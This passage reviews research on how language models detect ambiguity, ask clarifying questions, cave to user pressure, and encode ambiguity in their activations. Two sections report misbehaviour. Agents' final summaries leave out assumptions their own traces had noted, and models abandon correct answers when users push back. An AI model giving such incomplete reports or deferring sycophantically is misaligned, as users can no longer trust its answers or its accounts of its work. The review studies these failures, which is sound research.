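Shore and colleagues used AmbiEnt, an entailment dataset, to test whether the trade-off extends to other tasks. A model reads a premise and has to decide whether a second sentence follows from it. For example, "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late" implies that the nurse was late only if "she" is the nurse. AmbiEnt contains several kinds of ambiguity, including ambiguous pronouns, and the team used 62 pairs of ambiguous and clear items.

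Neither Llama nor GPT-4o flagged any of the 62 ambiguous items when allowed to answer "Ambiguous". When told to stop and consider the context, Llama flagged one and GPT-4o flagged 13. Both models answered roughly 70% of the clear items correctly. The team could not test the trade-off between detecting ambiguity and answering accurately on this task, because the models detected too little ambiguity for any improvement to reduce their accuracy. GPT-4o had flagged 83.37% of ambiguous AmbiCoref sentences when given the same option, so how often it answered "Ambiguous" depended heavily on the task.

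In *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026) showed open models two Chinese sentences at a time and asked which was more likely to cause ambiguity. A model can choose correctly even if it is generally too quick or too slow to call a sentence ambiguous. The ambiguity came from sentence structure, as in the English "saw the child with a telescope", not from pronouns. On the team's own dataset, models from the Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families chose correctly between 51% and 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

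The models did no better when they judged one sentence at a time. Qwen3-4B scored 42.65%, almost exactly what a model would get by calling every sentence ambiguous. Reasoning step by step helped in most cases. When the models translated the sentences into English repeatedly, their translations of ambiguous sentences varied more in meaning than their translations of clear ones. The ambiguity therefore affected what the models wrote, even though they could hardly identify it in one-word answers.

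### Asking more and more directly

How much help does a model need before it reports an ambiguity? Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?*, tested this with sentences like "The engineer attached the engine to the boxcar and sent it". Here "it" could be the engine, the boxcar or the train that they now form. If "detached … from" replaces "attached … to", "it" could still be either part, but there is no longer a train. The team gave 44 such pairs to two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B, using four prompts:

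| What the prompt asked | What the models answered |
|---|---|
| List all possible referents of "it" | Aya consistently listed one part only; Qwen listed both parts half the time; both rarely listed the whole |
| Choose between each part, the whole, "any of the above" and "none of the above" | Both usually chose the first part and almost never "any of the above" |
| Can "it" refer to the whole? | Yes for about 60% of the "attached" sentences |
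| Is "it" ambiguous? | Yes for every sentence |

The models that labeled all these pronouns ambiguous had almost never chosen "any of the above" when it was an option. In one sample reply about "John put the card into the envelope and hid it", the model chose the card and explained that "it" refers to the last object mentioned, but the last object mentioned is the envelope.

Dang and colleagues also asked whether "it" was ambiguous in clear sentences, and the models correctly said no in 97.7% of cases, so they were not simply agreeing with the question. But these clear sentences were much easier than AmbiCoref's. In "The chef prepared the dish and served it", the dish is the only thing "it" could sensibly refer to, so a model could succeed by counting the objects.

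When asked whether "it" could refer to the whole, Aya agreed about as often after "detached" as after "attached", so some of its agreement was indiscriminate. In one reply, it reasoned that a car with its suspension removed is still a car. Aya brought up the car in the suspension sentence only when the question mentioned it.

The models' probabilities reflected information that their answers often left out. The team cut the sentences off after "and sent the" and measured the probability each model gave to various next words. Qwen gave the name of the whole, such as "train", an average probability of 0.191 when the sentence used "attached" and 0.045 when it used "detached". Its predictions therefore depended on whether the parts had been joined, even though it seldom listed the whole as a possible referent.

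The models showed a similar pattern with plural pronouns. People are more likely to continue with "they" after "The waiter and the waitress were in the restaurant" than after a sentence about a waiter and a customer, whose roles have less in common. All three models in this part of the study, which added Llama 3.1 8B, also gave "they" a higher probability when the two roles were more alike. Qwen's average probability was 0.151 after those sentences and 0.075 after the others.

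Dang and colleagues did not test the four prompts on people, who might also overlook the train. The models they tested are far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, so the study is better evidence of how much the wording matters than of how often current models would notice the ambiguity.

### When the answer is elsewhere in the conversation

Newer models are good at interpreting pronouns in real text. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, collected 174 Reddit comments containing a form of "they". People and models decided whether it referred to a group, to a single specific person, or to anybody of a certain kind, as in "any expert and their students". The best model, Kimi K3 with web search, was right 94.5% of the time. A majority vote among people with a background in linguistics or English reached 86.2%. Only one of the 73 people scored higher than Kimi, getting 95.7% on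 a quarter of the material.

These scores do not show whether the models notice ambiguity, because Hartmann removed all comments that remained ambiguous in context. Some of the remaining comments were still unclear on their own. One user complained of seeing "them" post on social media without answering emails, and only an earlier comment in the thread showed that the pronoun referred to a single artist. A model with access to the thread had to recognise when it needed to use the earlier comments.

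Hartmann tested this with GPT-5, using 34 comments that could not be understood without the thread. With no instruction to hold back, GPT-5 looked up the thread for 28 of the 34, but also for 78 comments that were clear without it. When the prompt told it to be cautious about looking, it opened only 25 threads and missed 20 of the 34 comments that required the thread. As in the similar AmbiCoref result, an instruction changed how often the model expressed a need for more information but did not make it much better at judging when more information was needed.

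This result is limited evidence because Hartmann alone decided which comments needed the thread, and because opening a thread unnecessarily does little harm compared with refusing to answer a clear question. Opening the thread did not seem to help, though. GPT-5 was correct on 94% of the comments when it did not open the thread and 84% when it did, perhaps partly because it opened threads for the harder comments.

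### Questions the text cannot answer

The newest figures come from the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which developers use to test models for social bias based on age, gender, race and other characteristics. In one example, the members of a book club meet two organisers, one aged 78 and the other 22, and the question is who was forgetful. The text doesn't indicate who was, so the right answer is "cannot be determined". A second version adds that the 22-year-old could not remember some members' names, which makes the 22-year-old the right answer.

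BBQ thus pairs ambiguous and clear items as AmbiCoref does, and it penalises a model that always withholds an answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives these scores:

| Model | Correct when context is missing | Correct when context is supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 100% | 89.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 82.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.6% | 72.4% |
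| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.9% | 84.1% |

Mythos 5.1 answered "cannot be determined" at least 89.9 percentage points more often when the context was missing than when it was present, calculated the same way as for AmbiCoref. A model can therefore score highly on both kinds of item, at least in this format. The remaining trade-off favors caution, since all four models made more mistakes when the text contained the answer. Anthropic reports that on these items, Mythos 5.1 was marginally more likely to answer "cannot be determined" if naming the right person would confirm a stereotype than if it would contradict one.

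BBQ is an easier test of noticing than an ambiguous pronoun. It offers "cannot be determined" as a possible answer, so a model that chooses it has been prompted to consider whether information is missing. The gap in the text is also more obvious. The book club example gives no evidence that either organiser was forgetful, whereas "because she was late" establishes that somebody was late.

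## Do models raise ambiguity unasked in ordinary tasks?

The pronoun studies mostly used sentences that researchers wrote as tests. In ordinary use, ambiguity appears in questions, conversations and longer tasks that people give a model. Sometimes a word could refer to more than one thing, as when "she" could mean the doctor or the nurse. In other cases the request leaves out a detail, such as the year in "Who was the president?"

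Models released up to early 2025 answered almost every ambiguous factual question without asking what the user meant. Agents (models that carry out multi-step work with software tools) did little better in a May 2026 study, hardly ever telling users that they had made an assumption the user could change. In the best result, GPT-4o hedged or asked more than half the time when "it" in an English conversation could refer to two things already mentioned.

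### Answering a question and judging it

AmbigQA is a collection of factual questions that annotators marked as clear or ambiguous. They also rewrote each ambiguous question into several specific ones. For example, "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because different actresses played the part in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions.

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, drew 1,000 of these questions at random, 575 of them ambiguous. They asked ten models to answer each question and, separately, to judge whether it was ambiguous. Most of the ambiguities came from missing details, such as a date, a country or the version of a film. Some were ambiguities of reference, like "Who is Ben Stone?", which could be about several unrelated characters.

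Seven of the ten models answered more than 95% of the ambiguous questions, and Qwen2.5-7B answered the fewest, at 85.7%. No model asked a clarifying question in more than 4.9% of its replies. But when asked to judge whether the same questions were ambiguous, eight of the models correctly identified between 60% and 80% of them. Su and Cardie conclude that models can recognise ambiguity to some extent but rarely show it.

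The models' judgements of clear questions weaken that conclusion. The table gives the gap between the two rates of "ambiguous" judgements, as for AmbiCoref.

| Model | Ambiguous questions called ambiguous | Clear questions called ambiguous | Gap (points) | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 23.7 | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% | 41.4% | 19.8 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
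| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 18.4 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 49.2% | 11.1 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 9.1 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 60.5% | 4.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 24.4 | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 7.1 | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.5 | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 4.7 | 0.3% | 0.0% |

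Qwen2.5-14B labeled about two thirds of both the ambiguous and the unambiguous questions as ambiguous. GPT-4o labeled 65.4% of the rewritten questions as ambiguous, although the annotators had written each to have a single reading. GPT-4 made the opposite error and labeled almost no questions as ambiguous.

The judging prompt may have contributed, because it told the models to treat a question as ambiguous if it lacked context or could refer to different time periods, and most short questions would meet one of those conditions. Much of the apparent recognition was therefore a readiness to say "ambiguous" when asked about ambiguity. GPT-4.1 fits Su and Cardie's description better, since it had one of the widest gaps but asked for clarification on only two of the 575 ambiguous questions.

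Claude 3.5 Haiku asked the most clarifying questions, but it asked them slightly more often when the original question was clear than when it was ambiguous. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked less often, and almost only about ambiguous questions.

A model can flag an ambiguity without asking about it, by mentioning another reading in its answer. GPT-5 nano sorted the replies by whether they contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question, with no separate category for answers like this. A reply that named the actress in all three versions of *Annie* would count as an answer. So the study shows that the models rarely asked, but not how often they flagged the ambiguity while answering.

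GPT-5 nano's labels also sometimes contradict each other. Its separate labels imply that at least 99% of GPT-4.1's replies to ambiguous questions contained only an answer, but it put just 91.7% of those replies in the answer-only category. This gap of at least 7 percentage points matters because most of the rates for clarifying questions are below 1%.

### What retrieved text changes

Many assistants look up documents before they answer. Su and Cardie imitated this by attaching Wikipedia passages to each question. Average accuracy rose from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones, but the models asked for clarification even less often. On ambiguous questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate of asking fell from 4.9% to 2.4%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 2.3% to 0.3%.

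In the judging task, six of the ten models recognised fewer of the ambiguous questions when they had the passages. Su and Cardie suspect that models take supporting text as a sign that a question is answerable, without checking whether the text supports several readings. However, most models also called fewer clear questions ambiguous. The gap between the share of ambiguous questions and the share of clear questions that a model called ambiguous widened for nine of the ten, from 24.4 to 34.4 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The passages thus made most models better at telling the two kinds of question apart, even though the models asked fewer clarifying questions.

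When models explained why a question was ambiguous, they pointed to shared names more often than people did. People often mentioned the level of detail the user wanted, but models seldom did. For example, the answer to "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" might be a continent or a single battle.

The only figures in the study for newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, concern the accuracy of their answers.

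### When "it" could be two things

In *It Depends*, Ellinger and Groh (2025) tested models on ambiguous pronouns in short conversations. In one, the user asks for one sentence each about a helicopter, an owl and a drum. After the model replies, the user asks, "Why can it fly?" Drums can't fly, so "it" could be the helicopter or the owl. In the clear version, the conversation mentions only the helicopter and the drum. The test had 227 ambiguous conversations and 52 clear ones, each in five languages.

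The prompts didn't mention ambiguity, so any flagging was unprompted. Across the five models and five languages, 77.67% of replies to the ambiguous conversations answered without hedging. Only 29.52% of GPT-4o's English replies did so, and more than half either hedged, with phrases like "if you meant the owl", or asked which thing the user meant.

That is far above the 22.86% that Shore and colleagues measured for GPT-4o on AmbiCoref. The type of question may explain some of the difference. Owls and helicopters fly for different reasons, so a model can hardly explain why "it" flies without saying which one "it" refers to, whereas "Who asked for more food?" can be answered with just a name.

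Some of the answers counted as unhedged covered both readings instead of silently committing to one, such as a reply that explained how both the owl and the helicopter fly.

Some of the flagging was indiscriminate. Qwen3-32B hedged or asked in about 49% of its replies to ambiguous conversations, but it also did something other than answer plainly in about 30% of its replies to clear ones. The gap of about 19 points is similar to the better models' gaps when they judged AmbigQA questions.

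Adding the instruction "Respond in simple language" almost eliminated the flagging. Averaged over the five languages, the share of GPT-4o's replies that hedged fell from 35.06% to 1.67%, and the share that asked a clarifying question fell from 4.76% to 0.09%. These results suggest that people who may need simple wording, such as children, people with cognitive impairments and people still learning a language, would hear about the other reading much less often.

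Ellinger and Groh also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,388 pairs of better and worse replies, all from conversations about flying. They then tested it on ambiguous conversations about other properties, such as being sweet or able to swim. The share of replies they scored as correct rose from 13.46% to 96.45%.

The scoring was generous, though, because any clarifying question counted as correct. The trained model asked one in 60% of its replies, while a model that always replied "What do you mean?" would have scored 100%. The main results show that the trained model learned to ask clarifying questions, but they leave out its replies to clear conversations, so they don't show that it learned when to ask them.

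### Would a person have asked?

Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, compared models with people working in pairs to build structures in the video game Minecraft. The architect, who could see the target structure, gave instructions to the builder, who placed the blocks. In 100 of the recorded conversations, experts had marked phrases that could refer to more than one thing.

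The players asked 182 clarification questions in these conversations, but the team found only one that came near an ambiguous reference. Builders mostly asked about missing details, such as "what color blocks?" and "how should they be oriented". Many of the ambiguous phrases caused no problems. For example, when an architect said "that's perfect", it didn't matter exactly what "that" referred to. Builders also tended to act first and then ask "like that?", which let the architect correct them.

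Acting without asking first sometimes wasted effort. An architect told one builder to place blocks on each side of "the previous one", and the builder chose the wrong block and had to redo the work. Given the same conversation up to that point, a model asked which of two places the architect meant.

The team counted such questions for 16 ambiguous references to objects or places in the game. The human builders asked about none of them, DeepSeek-R1 8B asked about three, and Llama 3.3 70B asked about five. These counts are too small to rank the models, and one person decided which questions were relevant. The prompt also required the models to include a question if an instruction was potentially unclear. Their questions therefore show that they could identify some ambiguous references when told to look for them, but not whether they would do so unprompted.

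Madge and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps models ask clarifying questions. Llama 2 13B asked about none of the 16 references by default, but about three when the prompt included a worked example of reasoning. That example ended with the model asking which of three blue blocks to put a red block on, so Llama 2 may just have been copying the example.

The human results still help in interpreting the other studies. People working together on a task may choose not to ask about an ambiguity because a mistake is easy to fix, so a builder's silence does not show that the builder missed it.

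### What agents write while working and what they report

Mistakes are harder to catch when an agent works alone for an hour and delivers something that looks finished. In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Martell and colleagues (2026) studied this with 51 data-science tasks in which the agent has to predict one column of a table. They made the tasks ambiguous by removing a detail. In one original task, the agent had to predict the number of bikes rented each hour. For the ambiguous version, the team renamed that column "val_1", added a plausible fake column, "val_2", and asked the agent to predict the "value". Both columns contained the same numbers in a different order, so the agent could not tell from the data which one the user wanted.

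The five agents built a working model for an unintended target in 39% to 63% of these tasks. Those figures alone are weak evidence of whether the agents noticed the ambiguity, because an agent guessing between the two columns would be wrong about half the time, and so would one that noticed the ambiguity but still had to pick. Always choosing "val_1" would be wrong in 39% of tasks.

The better evidence comes from what the agents wrote. They had no way to ask a question in this condition, but they could have flagged their assumption in the final summary. The team had a language model code two texts separately for each run. One was the trace, meaning the reasoning and code that the agent produced while working, and the other was the summary that it gave the user at the end. The table shows the percentage of runs in each category:

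| Agent | Trace names the ambiguity | Trace only hints at it | Summary invites the user to change the choice | Summary only states the choice | Summary mentions no assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64 | 25 | 0 | 75 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 46 | 0 | 56 | 44 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 28 | 4 | 65 | 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 44 | 0 | 12 | 88 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0 | 52 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

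Gemini 3 Flash stated in 64% of its traces that the target was unclear, but none of its summaries told the user that the choice could be changed. GPT-5.4 was the only agent that told users this, in 4% of its summaries. A user who read only the summaries would have had little idea how often the agents had noted that the target was unclear.

Stoisser and colleagues apply a strict standard, calling all of these silent commitments except the few that invited a change. An attentive user who reads that the model predicts "val_1" could object, even without being told that "val_2" was an equally good candidate. The summaries that mentioned no assumption are clearer cases of silent commitment, and their share ranged from 25% for Gemini 3 Flash to 88% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

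In the bike task, Gemini 3 Flash added the "val_1" and "val_2" columns together to get a total instead of choosing one. It inferred that they were rentals by casual and registered customers, but "val_1" was already the total and "val_2" was fake.

A second set of 61 tasks instead left out how the predictions would be scored. For instance, an agent detecting cactuses in aerial photographs needs to know whether to submit a probability or a yes-or-no answer for each photograph. Gemini 3 Flash's traces hinted at this omission in 9% of runs, and the other four agents' traces never did. The agents seem not to have noticed it, although a model can encode information that it never writes down.

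### Giving the agents a chance to ask

The team also let the agents ask one question before starting each task. When the prompt simply offered this option, the agents asked in 94% to 100% of the tasks with an unclear target column, but also in 51% to 100% of the clear versions. Many of the unnecessary questions were about style or repeated what was already in the prompt.

Another prompt told the agents to ask only if they couldn't solve the task from the information they had, and warned of a penalty for unnecessary questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro then asked in 94% of the ambiguous tasks and none of the clear ones, while GPT-5.4 asked in 33% of the ambiguous tasks and 4% of the clear ones. When the missing detail was the scoring method, Gemini 3.1 Pro still asked in 70% of the ambiguous tasks, but GPT-5.4 never did.

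Gemini 3.1 Pro could therefore identify the unclear targets when the prompt made it consider whether to ask. Without that prompt, it never told users that they could change its choice of target. Its final summaries almost never mentioned the ambiguity, and an inability to recognise it can't explain why.

Asking questions also improved GPT-5.4's results. Its average score on the target tasks was 0.61 with the original instructions, 0.32 with the ambiguous ones and 0.52 when it could ask. A second model answered its questions truthfully and immediately, which real users may not do. The tasks are also artificial because most real tables have more informative column names than "val_1".

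### Missing details are easier to spot than unclear actions

Guessing can do more damage when an agent can email people, move money or delete files. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 17 agents pairs of tasks that differed in one respect. The agent should carry out one task and refuse or ask for clarification on the other. The eight kinds of problem included instructions that omitted a necessary detail and instructions that could mean more than one action.

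All but one of the agents did better with missing details than with unclear actions. In pairs where GPT-5.5 completed the clear task, it refused or asked in 71.2% of the tasks with a missing detail but only 37.1% of those with an unclear action. The figures were 76.1% and 34.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 73.0% and 57.7% for Claude Opus 4.7. Each kind of problem had only 30 to 39 pairs, so the figures for individual agents are imprecise.

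One possible reason is that a missing detail can stop an agent from finishing a task, since software may not accept a booking without a date. When an instruction has two meanings, the agent can finish by carrying out either one. Similarly, a model can give a complete answer about an ambiguous pronoun by naming either the doctor or the nurse.

### The newest models and real users

Models from late 2026 are good at finding missing details when told to look for them. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 software tasks built from paid jobs on the freelance site Upwork. Each agent received an incomplete request and questioned a simulated client before starting work. It then answered questions about what the client wanted. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on these questions, Claude Fable 5.1 84.3% and Claude Opus 5 84.0%.

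The instructions required the agents to clarify important details, so these scores don't show what the agents would do unasked. No published study appears to have measured how often this generation of models points out ambiguous references or missing details without such an instruction.

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 real sessions between users and coding agents, and found that 56% of the first instructions left out something that later proved necessary. But asking the user isn't always the best response, because 52% of the useful requirements that users added later could have been worked out from the project itself. Users also may not know the answer. A user who asks for a tool that retries failed payments may not realise that some of those payments went through, so a good agent would check the records to avoid charging anyone twice.

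These sessions came from *SWE-chat* (2026), a larger collection of real coding work. The paper reports that agents rarely stop to ask users for clarification. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) seems at first to conflict with this. It draws on millions of interactions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and its other services. According to Anthropic's summary, which CFA UK reposted, people working on the hardest tasks interrupt Claude Code less than half as often as it pauses to ask them for clarification.

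The two findings are compatible, because people may interrupt so rarely that an agent stopping twice as often would still stop rarely. Most of the stops had little to do with ambiguity. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents*, a blog post about Anthropic's study, reports that 35% of stops offered the user a choice between approaches, 21% sought diagnostic information and 13% were meant to clarify vague requests. Neither the Claude Code figures nor the *SWE-chat* finding shows how many ambiguous requests the agents carried out without comment.

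## If a model admits the ambiguity when questioned, had it noticed before?

A model that admits an ambiguity when questioned may not have noticed it earlier, since models often change an answer just because a user questions it. Stronger evidence comes from models' activations, which simple classifiers can often use to detect that a question is ambiguous before the model starts to answer. But some of these classifiers may be detecting the question's length, and none of the studies used ambiguous pronouns.

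### Three accounts of a late "yes"

Suppose a model answers that the nurse was late, then agrees when asked that "she" could be the doctor. It may have registered both readings while processing the sentence and mentioned only one. It may have encoded only one reading and worked out the other when the user asked about it. Or it may have said "yes" only because the user suggested the second reading, in which case it would have agreed to a wrong suggestion too. Any of these explanations could have produced the follow-up answers from 2023, in which the rate of "yes" ranged from 26% to 85%.

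Researchers can test whether these models noticed an ambiguity without mentioning it. The models process text from left to right, so the activations at each word depend only on that word and the ones before it. A follow-up question adds new activations but can't alter the ones already computed for the original sentence. If a model had already noticed the ambiguity, those earlier activations should contain some sign of it.

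The three accounts predict different results in three tests:

| Account | Same follow-up about a clear sentence | "Is the nurse the only person 'she' could be?" | Activations before the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unspoken noticing | "No" | "No" | Differ between ambiguous and clear sentences |
| Late computation | "No" | "No" | Need not differ |
| Mere agreement | "Yes" | "Yes" | Need not differ |

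A neutral question such as "Who could 'she' refer to?" also helps detect mere agreement, because it gives the model no suggestion to agree with. But better questions can't show when the model noticed the ambiguity. It could answer correctly even if it worked out the second reading only after being asked, so showing that it noticed earlier requires evidence from before the follow-up.

### Hits and false alarms

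Suppose two models each judge 100 ambiguous and 100 clear sentences. Model A labels 70 of each kind "ambiguous", while model B gives that label to 70 of the ambiguous sentences and 10 of the clear ones. Without the clear sentences, both would score 70%, and the test would not show that only model B distinguishes the two kinds.

Calling an ambiguous sentence ambiguous is a hit, and calling a clear sentence ambiguous is a false alarm. The difference between the two rates, the same measure as for AmbiCoref, is 0 for model A and 60 percentage points for model B.

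Gemma, the model that answered "yes" to nearly everything in the study by Karamolegkou and colleagues, is a real example of model A. Its accuracy mostly reflected the share of ambiguous sentences in each set. It scored 52.5% on the set that tested for sentences with two possible structures, where roughly half the sentences were ambiguous. On sets with a smaller share of ambiguous sentences, it scored 26.8% for words with several meanings and 24.7% for words that sound alike.

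Most of the models Su and Cardie tested also called many clear questions ambiguous. The two small models that Dang and colleagues tested did much better on clear sentences, but their prompts included worked examples, which may have shown them when to say "no". The 2023 study did not report a false-alarm rate to compare with its follow-up answers.

### How easily models give way

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to defer to the user at the expense of accuracy. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) recounts an early measurement of it, a 2023 experiment by Laban and colleagues. Asking ten models only "are you sure?" made them change 46% of their answers, averaged over seven classification tasks.

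Models differ greatly in how often they change an answer when challenged, so one model's rate is a poor guide to another's. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested three small open models from 2024 on multiple-choice questions, using objections that gave no reason and named no other answer. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer on 38.6% of the eligible questions, Mistral 7B on 10.7% and Gemma 2 9B on 0.8%.

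If a challenge made models reconsider their answers, it should fix some errors as well as cause some. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that empty challenges turned correct answers into incorrect ones, but neither challenges nor asking again corrected wrong answers. It also tested the effect of a user's disagreement separately from that of the answer the user proposed, and found that for short factual answers the proposed answer had almost all of the effect. The follow-up "Could 'she' refer to the other person instead?" also proposes an answer, but as a question, and measured sycophancy can change substantially depending on whether the user asks or asserts.

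The largest test of recent models is by Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, who ran about 760,000 replayed conversations with eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each conversation contained a question, an answer, one line from the user and a request to answer again. A control deleted the user's line and left everything else the same. The effect of a line is then

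Δ = P(answer changes | line present) − P(answer changes | line deleted).

The control matters because models sometimes change their answers without any pressure. On long calculations, Claude Haiku 4.5 did so up to 26% of the time. Laban and colleagues had no such control, so their 46% figure may include changes that the question didn't cause.

The table shows Δ in percentage points for four models judging whether actions in 240 short stories were wrong. In one condition, the user fairly confidently stated the opposite verdict, and in the other, the user mildly questioned the answer without offering a verdict.

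| Model | Opposite verdict | Mild challenge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Across ten of the models, the two rankings were almost unrelated, so knowing how a model responds to one kind of pressure doesn't help predict its response to the other. The pronoun follow-up partly resembles both kinds, since it names an alternative without presenting it as correct.

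Models gave way far more often when they had been unsure to begin with. Huang and Zhang asked each question repeatedly and measured uncertainty as

u = 1 − |2p − 1|,

where p is the share of answers giving one of the two verdicts. It is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. A model that named the nurse 70% of the time would have u = 0.6. For items with u of at least 0.35, the opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger than for items with u = 0. On ten such items, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer 91.7 points more often than in the control.

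A model can be sure of its answer even when the sentence is ambiguous, though. The 2023 models usually gave the same name every time, as a model with a firm stereotype would. Firm answers can also change under pressure. In one story, the narrator pours water on an open wound to clean it. Claude Sonnet 5 called this acceptable in all 21 preliminary answers, but called it wrong after a user said it was wrong.

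### Working it out or giving in

Arithmetic helps to distinguish a model that works something out only when questioned from one that just agrees with the questioner, because there is a right answer and the model can show its working. Huang and Zhang had models track two changing numbers through a short program, then challenged the models' answers.

In the control, 15% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies contained written calculations. Under four of the six polite challenges, the share rose to 70–91%, and most of those replies ended with the right answer. When the user stated the opposite answer, replies with calculations contributed 29.7 points to the effect and replies without them only 2.2, so the challenge had mostly made the model calculate again.

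Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, changed its answer 98% of the time when it wrote no calculations under the same pressure. It also abandoned correct answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones. A user who saw only the final answers might have thought both models were reconsidering.

A reply about a pronoun could show similar work by giving a reason the doctor might have been late, such as traffic. That is weaker evidence than a calculation, because a model could easily invent the reason to support a "yes" it had already given.

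### A lean towards "yes" or "no"

People tend to agree with statements regardless of what they believe, which is why survey designers avoid yes-or-no questions. Daniel Braun tested five language models for this acquiescence bias on nine tasks in English, German and Polish, and found that rephrasing questions as yes-or-no questions significantly changed the models' answers (*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, 2025).

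Huang and Zhang measured the lean by asking about each action in two ways, whether it was wrong and whether it was acceptable. A consistent model says "yes" to exactly one of these. The bias is

β = P(yes | "wrong?") + P(yes | "acceptable?") − 1,

which is positive for a lean towards "yes" and negative for a lean towards "no". Without pressure, β stayed within 6.6 percentage points of zero on the moral questions. Under pressure it moved clearly towards "no" in 37 of 90 combinations of model and user line, and towards "yes" in only 9. The largest shift was 26.4 points towards "no", for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

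So we can't assume that recent models say "yes" to everything. A pronoun study could control for a bias towards either answer by asking whether "she" could be the doctor in half the questions and whether "she" could only be the nurse in the other half. The 2023 study used only the first kind of question, so a bias towards "no" might have hidden some recognition of the ambiguity.

### Reading and changing activations

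A linear probe looks for signs of ambiguity before the model answers. A model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers at each of its layers. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, by Zhang, Duan and colleagues, averages these lists over the T tokens of a question:

h̄ = (1/T) Σₜ hₜ.

The probe then estimates the probability that the question is ambiguous as

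ŷ = σ(w · h̄ + b), where σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵃ).

Training sets the weights w and the constant b but leaves the language model unchanged. A position in the list (a "neuron" in the study) with a large weight helps separate the two kinds of question.

The team trained probes on 400 ambiguous and 400 clear questions and tested them on 1,000 of each. Across three models and two question sets, the probes were right 90.65% to 97.10% of the time. Their accuracy levelled off before the fifth layer, so the signal appeared early in processing. When the team prompted the same models to identify ambiguous questions or ask about them, accuracy was only 47% to 60%. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) likewise found that clear and ambiguous medical questions are linearly separable in models' activations.

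A probe shows only that the activations differ. Activation steering tests whether changing them changes the reply. The researcher adds a vector v to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength and direction of the change. Zhang and colleagues steered the models on ambiguous questions they had answered directly, and counted how often they now abstained by refusing or asking for clarification. The team steered either all the neurons or just the one to three that mattered most to the probe. All figures are percentages:

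| Model | Questions | Probe accuracy, all neurons | Probe accuracy, 1–3 neurons | Abstained, 1–3 neurons steered | Abstained, all neurons steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | AmbigQA | 93.30 | 90.30 | 18.0 | 68.8 |
| Mistral 7B | SituatedQA | 94.14 | 92.35 | 23.8 | 73.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AmbigQA | 90.65 | 88.60 | 52.0 | 62.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SituatedQA | 95.40 | 94.00 | 50.4 | 93.2 |
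| Gemma 7B | AmbigQA | 95.25 | 92.00 | 13.2 | 53.6 |
| Gemma 7B | SituatedQA | 97.10 | 96.90 | 11.6 | 56.8 |

The way the team found v weakens these figures as evidence that the models register ambiguity and could act on it. They compared activations for 100 clear questions with activations for 100 ambiguous questions on which the model had already abstained, so the vector may represent a general tendency to refuse.

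Some of the published replies fit that explanation. After steering, Gemma answered a question about Iraq's current prime minister by saying it lacked real-time information. When asked for the most-viewed video on YouTube, Llama replied that it could not search for a specific video. Neither reply mentions a second reading. The team checked whether the probe would misfire on clear questions, but not whether steering would make the models refuse those questions too.

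### Is the probe detecting ambiguity or length?

The clear questions in this study were rewritten versions of the ambiguous ones, usually with words added. For example, "Who was the president in 1989?" became "Who was the president in 1989 in Russia?" A probe could therefore score well by detecting question length instead of ambiguity.

This is a particular concern in Mistral 7B, where the probe relied mainly on neuron 2070. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that many models have a few activations that are thousands of times larger than the rest and nearly constant whatever the text. In Mistral 7B, these activations occur in neuron 2070.

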